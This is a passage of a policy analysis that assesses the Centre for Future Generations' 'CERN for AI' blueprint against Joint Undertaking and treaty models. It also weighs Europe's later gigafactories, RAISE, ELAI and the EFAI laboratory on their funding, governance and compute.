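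The voting rules would have to change too. The Commission, representing the EU, holds half the votes on EuroHPC's board and can't split them. Countries' votes depend on their contributions only for certain decisions about individual supercomputers, which need a 75% majority. For some other decisions, only EU member states share the remaining half, so the UK, Switzerland and Canada would have no vote. CFG wanted these countries to be full members and offered the Commission at most a tie-breaking seat. But the EU budget is the first funding source CFG lists, so the Commission would have good reason to ask for more.

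EuroHPC has also attracted very little private money. By the end of 2024, its private members had contributed €2.8 million towards a target of €900 million. The European Court of Auditors blamed the rules, which exclude these members from investments such as supercomputers and leave them only a small share of projects to support. The shortfall therefore doesn't show that companies would refuse to pay under a new regulation without these restrictions, but a funding target is of little use unless the rules let partners contribute.

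Making the institution a Joint Undertaking would improve on the blueprint's oversight. EuroHPC answers to the EU's auditors and anti-fraud investigators, people can complain about its decisions to the European Ombudsman, and the European Parliament reviews its spending every year. Similar rules would provide some of the outside oversight missing for the top board CFG proposes. But they are designed to catch misspent money and maladministration, and would help little in judging whether a model was safe to release.

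Joint Undertakings are also less permanent than CERN. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) establishes EuroHPC only until the end of 2033. Any member can leave with six months' notice, although it must still honour earlier commitments. An institution that replaces billions of euros' worth of chips every four years would need firmer commitments from its members.

A Joint Undertaking could probably meet most of CFG's requirements if the Council wrote unusual rules on pay, votes and withdrawal. But the main attraction of a Joint Undertaking was that it could be set up quickly, and governments would need more time to negotiate each of these rules.

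### The treaty alternative

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, want a CERN for AI that is much closer to the original CERN. A group of EU countries and like-minded partners would set up a single research centre by treaty. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises their proposal, which builds on a CAIRNE report from December 2025.

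Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success partly to its independence. Its treaty gives it stable funding for decades, and neither the Commission nor any single country controls it. Each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the governing council. CERN also takes only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests. CFG would instead put only political representatives on the board and let companies pay but not vote. CERN's arrangement has advantages on both points, because a scientist with a vote is harder to ignore than an outside adviser, and a company that supplies a large part of the budget may have influence without a vote. But raising €30–35 billion would be even harder with public money alone.

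CFG's main objection is the time it would take. Seifert's *all sounds good except when you look* puts CERN's path from the first proposal, in a speech in December 1949, to full ratification at almost four and a half years. Frontier AI would change a great deal in that time. However, the comparison with EuroHPC's ten months is unfair, because CERN's count starts with a speech and EuroHPC's with a formal legal proposal. CERN's founders settled the convention and its financing about 13 months after they began writing it, and ratification took roughly another year. The fairer comparison is therefore about two years against ten months, and a Joint Undertaking may need a further year or two before it can manage its own money.

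CERN's founders also began work before ratification. Eleven countries signed an initial agreement more than two years earlier, and the search for a site started soon afterwards. European governments could do the same for AI by setting up a small interim body to hire people and start research while they negotiate the treaty. Buying €25 billion of data centres under an interim agreement would be harder, but the first research programmes would not need them all.

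Another weakness of a treaty, which CFG did not raise, is that governments can't easily change it. That is also its strength, but an AI institution may need to change its own rules quickly as models become more dangerous. The founders could therefore put only the funding, membership and basic voting rights in the treaty and leave the safety rules to the board.

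## How was the proposal received, and what has Europe set up since?

CAIRNE's treaty plan is one of many that, like CFG's, are called a "CERN for AI". The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, counted 14 proposals and three projects under that label. Plans with that name differ a great deal. The Commission's advisers proposed support for scientists who use AI, while CFG proposed a laboratory for training the largest models. The label's popularity is therefore weak evidence of support for CFG's blueprint, because someone who supports a CERN for AI may oppose most of what CFG proposed, and a politician can promise one without choosing between these plans.

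### Would a European laboratory always be behind?

Konrad Seifert, who has also written about how long CERN took to set up, defended CFG. Two of the main criticisms apply to almost any European laboratory.

An article in Research Professional News argued that EuroHPC already gives Europe a sufficient base. This is partly right, because a new laboratory could use Europe's shared supercomputers instead of building its own. But EuroHPC could supply only some of the computing power CFG wanted, and none of the researchers.

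A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argued that unless AI development pauses, a European laboratory would trail the leaders by two or three generations of models, and an inspection agency would do more for safety.

Figures from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) itself support the first half of that argument. According to its *Frontier AI initiative*, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate, a budget that pays for a leading model one year covers 29% of the cost the next year and 8% the year after. CFG concluded that Europe must hurry before entry becomes too expensive, but hurrying would help only if the budget then grew about as fast as the costs.

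CFG also changed its account of DeepSeek, the blueprint's example of success with few resources. It later told the Commission, in its *Response to the call for evidence*, that DeepSeek's efficiency still depended on billion-dollar infrastructure comparable to that of Western laboratories. The later account makes catching up look much harder.

CFG's best reply is that the laboratory would not need to catch up, because it would pursue approaches that companies neglect. The submission's examples are making AI systems report their beliefs and reasoning accurately, and reducing the risks that arise when AI systems interact. It also repeats an estimate from an earlier CFG report that the AI industry spends about 2% of its research budget on safety, against 50–90% in other industries. A laboratory could do useful work on such problems with models a generation or two old, although some dangers may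 appear only in the newest ones.

The reply is weaker as a defence of CFG's economic and security arguments. A bank or grid operator will compare any model with the best American one, and a European model two generations behind would have to be far more reliable to win the contract. That could happen if a neglected approach proved much better than the standard ones, but CFG's example assumed that only about one programme in ten would succeed.

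An inspection agency would cost far less and would examine the models that pose the most danger today. But it would need legal power over American and Chinese companies, and staff who understand how frontier models work, whom a public laboratory could train. If safety were the only goal, it would still be better to set up the agency first. CFG also wanted European models and industry, which an agency would not provide.

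A public laboratory might also become another competitor in the AI race. In its paper on the Frontier AI Initiative, CFG argued that a non-profit would escape the pressure on companies to "release or perish", but it also called for urgent action so that Europe would not miss its chance. Governments can put as much pressure on a laboratory as shareholders can when they are in a hurry, as they are now. On 30 November 2026, Euronews' *Raport wysłannika UE* (2026) reported an EU envoy's finding that Europe has 12–18 months to stay in the race with the United States and China.

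### The gigafactories

In February 2025, shortly after the blueprint appeared, the EU announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. According to *Europe Expands Push for AI Sovereignty With Major Investments*, €50 billion would come from public sources and €150 billion from private investors. The EU also planned a €20 billion programme for AI gigafactories, data centres with more than 100,000 processors each.

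By the time the EU called for bids on 30 July 2026, the gigafactory plan had grown to up to seven sites and €30 billion, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Of that, €10 billion would be public money, and the EU hoped private investors would provide the rest. The total is close to CFG's price for the whole institution and more than the €25 billion it wanted for data centres. But Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed.

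The EU itself would contribute at most €5 billion. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* gives the limits as €500 million for each of four sites and €1 billion for each of three larger ones. National governments would presumably have to provide the other half of the public money.

This money buys compute, while CFG wanted an institution that would also hire researchers and choose what they work on. CFG saw the gigafactories as the hardware for such an institution, but expected the EU to control their computing power only in proportion to public investment. If each site had 100,000 chips and a third of the money were public, the public share would be about 33,000 chips per site. CFG's campuses would have had 80,000 chips each, about the minimum it thought necessary to train a leading model. The public share across seven sites would total about 233,000 chips,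 more than half of CFG's total, but no single site would have enough, so a European laboratory that wanted to train a very large model would also have to rent private capacity.

The gigafactories will also open late. Bids were due by 12 November 2026, the Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. A site that takes the full 18 months will open in the second half of 2028, after the envoy's 12–18 months are over.

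Most of the chips will probably be American, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. CFG's plan had the same weakness, because it based its cost estimates on Nvidia's hardware and covered European chips only in a research programme.

### RAISE

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the Commission's scheme to coordinate AI research and its use in science. In its submission, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argued that RAISE could become the research hub of its CERN for AI. CFG wanted an independent body, perhaps a Joint Undertaking, organised as in the blueprint. This body would be the main user of the public share of the gigafactories, but could start before they were ready, using smaller public facilities and rented cloud computing. It would spend heavily on trustworthiness before moving towards applications.

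In a later press release on what it called the RAISE trilemma, the Centre for Future Generations warned that without focus the scheme could become "everything and nothing at once".

So far, RAISE looks much more like the scheme CFG warned about than the one it wanted. The Commission launched RAISE in November 2025 as a virtual institute with a €107 million pilot (Gülen, 2025, *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science*). Gülen also lists €600 million for gigafactory access, which presumably comes from a separate budget, since it is more than five times the pilot's total.

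In October 2026, RAISE opened the RAISE Hub. EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes it as a gateway where researchers can find data, computing power and expertise. The Commission also began asking companies and foundations to contribute models, computing power and software licences. The first to pledge included Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI company Mistral, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). This may help scientists, but CFG had wanted RAISE to make Europe less dependent on companies like Nvidia and Google DeepMind.

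The part of RAISE closest to CFG's idea is the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), which won the competition to run a pilot virtual institute. Led by the University of Copenhagen, it brings together 33 partner institutions and 21 supporting ones from 17 countries. Some are from the UK, Switzerland and Canada, which CFG also wanted to include. Its research topics include the efficiency, safety and security of AI. According to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026), work will begin on 1 January 2027, and the Commission will provide €17 million over five years.

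That is €3.4 million a year, or about €103,000 for each partner. At the average staff cost in CFG's budget, the whole sum would employ seven people. ELAI can help good research groups work together, but its funding is too small to pay for a laboratory that trains large models.

### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

France, Germany and the Commission announced a more ambitious project in November 2025, the European Frontier AI Initiative. They wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit in frontier AI. CFG endorsed it and proposed that the gigafactories provide compute, RAISE coordinate existing researchers, and the new initiative do the research best done in-house, especially work that attackers could misuse.

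The Centre for Future Generations also set five conditions for success:

- a precise mission centred on interpretability, robustness and human agency
- a way to share computing power, data and money among the contributors
- strong security for sensitive research
- a leader with both technical credibility and political skill
- fast governance that does not depend on consensus

Most of these come from the blueprint. CFG also repeated its Deloitte figure on trust and adoption. But it dropped the demand for €30–35 billion and welcomed a much smaller project, saying it had the resources for world-class progress.

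Two smaller efforts followed. Germany's SPRIN-D launched a €125 million programme to create frontier AI laboratories, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*.

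On 2 December 2026, European leaders launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. The French presidency's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for private venture capital and need too much computing power for universities. Petropoulos and colleagues had used almost the same test to choose research programmes.

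EFAI is probably the Frontier AI Initiative under a new name. The names have the same initials, France, Germany and the Commission back both, and both are plans for a non-profit laboratory that combines public and private resources. If so, the project is late. The founders wanted to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, and EFAI should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

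EFAI is closer to the institution CFG proposed than anything else Europe has set up, because it would have its own laboratory and large-scale compute. The resemblance does not show that CFG influenced EFAI. Von der Leyen had promised to pool Europe's resources for AI before CFG published its first report, and the two designs differ in most details.

| | CFG's design | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | European Economic Area, UK, Switzerland and Canada | Seven EU countries, with the Commission |
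| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, awaiting approval |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years, mainly public | More than €1 billion to start, including €800 million in private money over five years |
| Compute | 400,000 chips in its own data centres | 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, planned for five years |
| Openness | Open by default, with a secure tier for dangerous work | Based on open science |

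### How far EFAI's resources would go

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. At 80% utilisation, CFG's 400,000 chips would provide about 2.8 billion GPU-hours a year. EFAI's 100 million GPU-hours is less than 4% of that, or the output of about 14,300 chips. CFG priced the newest chips available in 2024, so the real gap would be wider if EFAI used older chips and narrower if it used newer ones.

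EFAI could still train large models. If its chips matched Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and ran at 40% of that chip's top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, its yearly compute would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. EFAI could pass that threshold with less than a tenth of its yearly compute. The full year's compute would be plenty for testing unusual ideas at a serious scale, but not enough to keep up with companies whose costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

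EFAI would also have far less money than CFG proposed. If the €1 billion covers five years, EFAI will have about €200 million a year, roughly 2% of what CFG wanted. The compute would apparently come on top. CFG's figures for hardware, buildings and electricity imply a cost of about €2.30 per chip-hour if the equipment lasts four years, so EFAI's allotment might be worth another €230 million a year. Together, the two would be about 4% of the annual budget CFG proposed. CFG cited a forecast from the research group Epoch AI that frontier training would require billion-dollar budgets from 2027, and EFAI's starting money for several years is about the size of one such budget.

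This makes EFAI a test of the cheaper version of CFG's argument, in which Europe backs a few neglected lines of research instead of trying to match the leaders' spending. But the early research priorities overlap with what companies already do. According to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, the Frontier AI Initiative's list included reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), AI agents, AI for robots and other physical systems, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The leading companies work intensively on the first two, whereas CFG would have started with interpretability and robustness. EFAI's founders promise to go beyond large language models, so they may choose more unusual approaches within the listed fields.

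The private money is the most surprising part, because EuroHPC attracted very little from companies. EFAI's founding partners, which include the American chip company AMD and the German technology group Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million, though they have five years to pay it. Companies will evidently promise large sums to a European AI project under the right conditions. The partners would supply up to four-fifths of EFAI's starting money, which would make it harder to limit companies to the advisory role CFG wanted. AMD also has a particular interest, since it hopes to sell chips to the gigafactories.

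The countries' contribution is less certain than the companies' commitment. The countries are "planning" to provide the computing time, and they will need to find it on machines that other researchers also want. In 2024, 100 million GPU-hours would have taken up almost half the capacity of the 32,000 AI chips in Europe's shared supercomputers.

EFAI's legal form, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, was not among the six models The Good Lobby compared for CFG. This form lets a group of EU countries run a project together once the Commission approves it, so the seven founders can go ahead without the Council regulation that CFG's Joint Undertaking would have needed. A small group of willing countries should also find it easier to agree than the 33 CFG had in mind.

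The consortium's rules will matter most for security and control. EFAI has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Scientific advice is useful, but someone must also have the power to keep a dangerous model private. EFAI could face that decision, because it promises open science and has enough compute to pass the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold several times a year.
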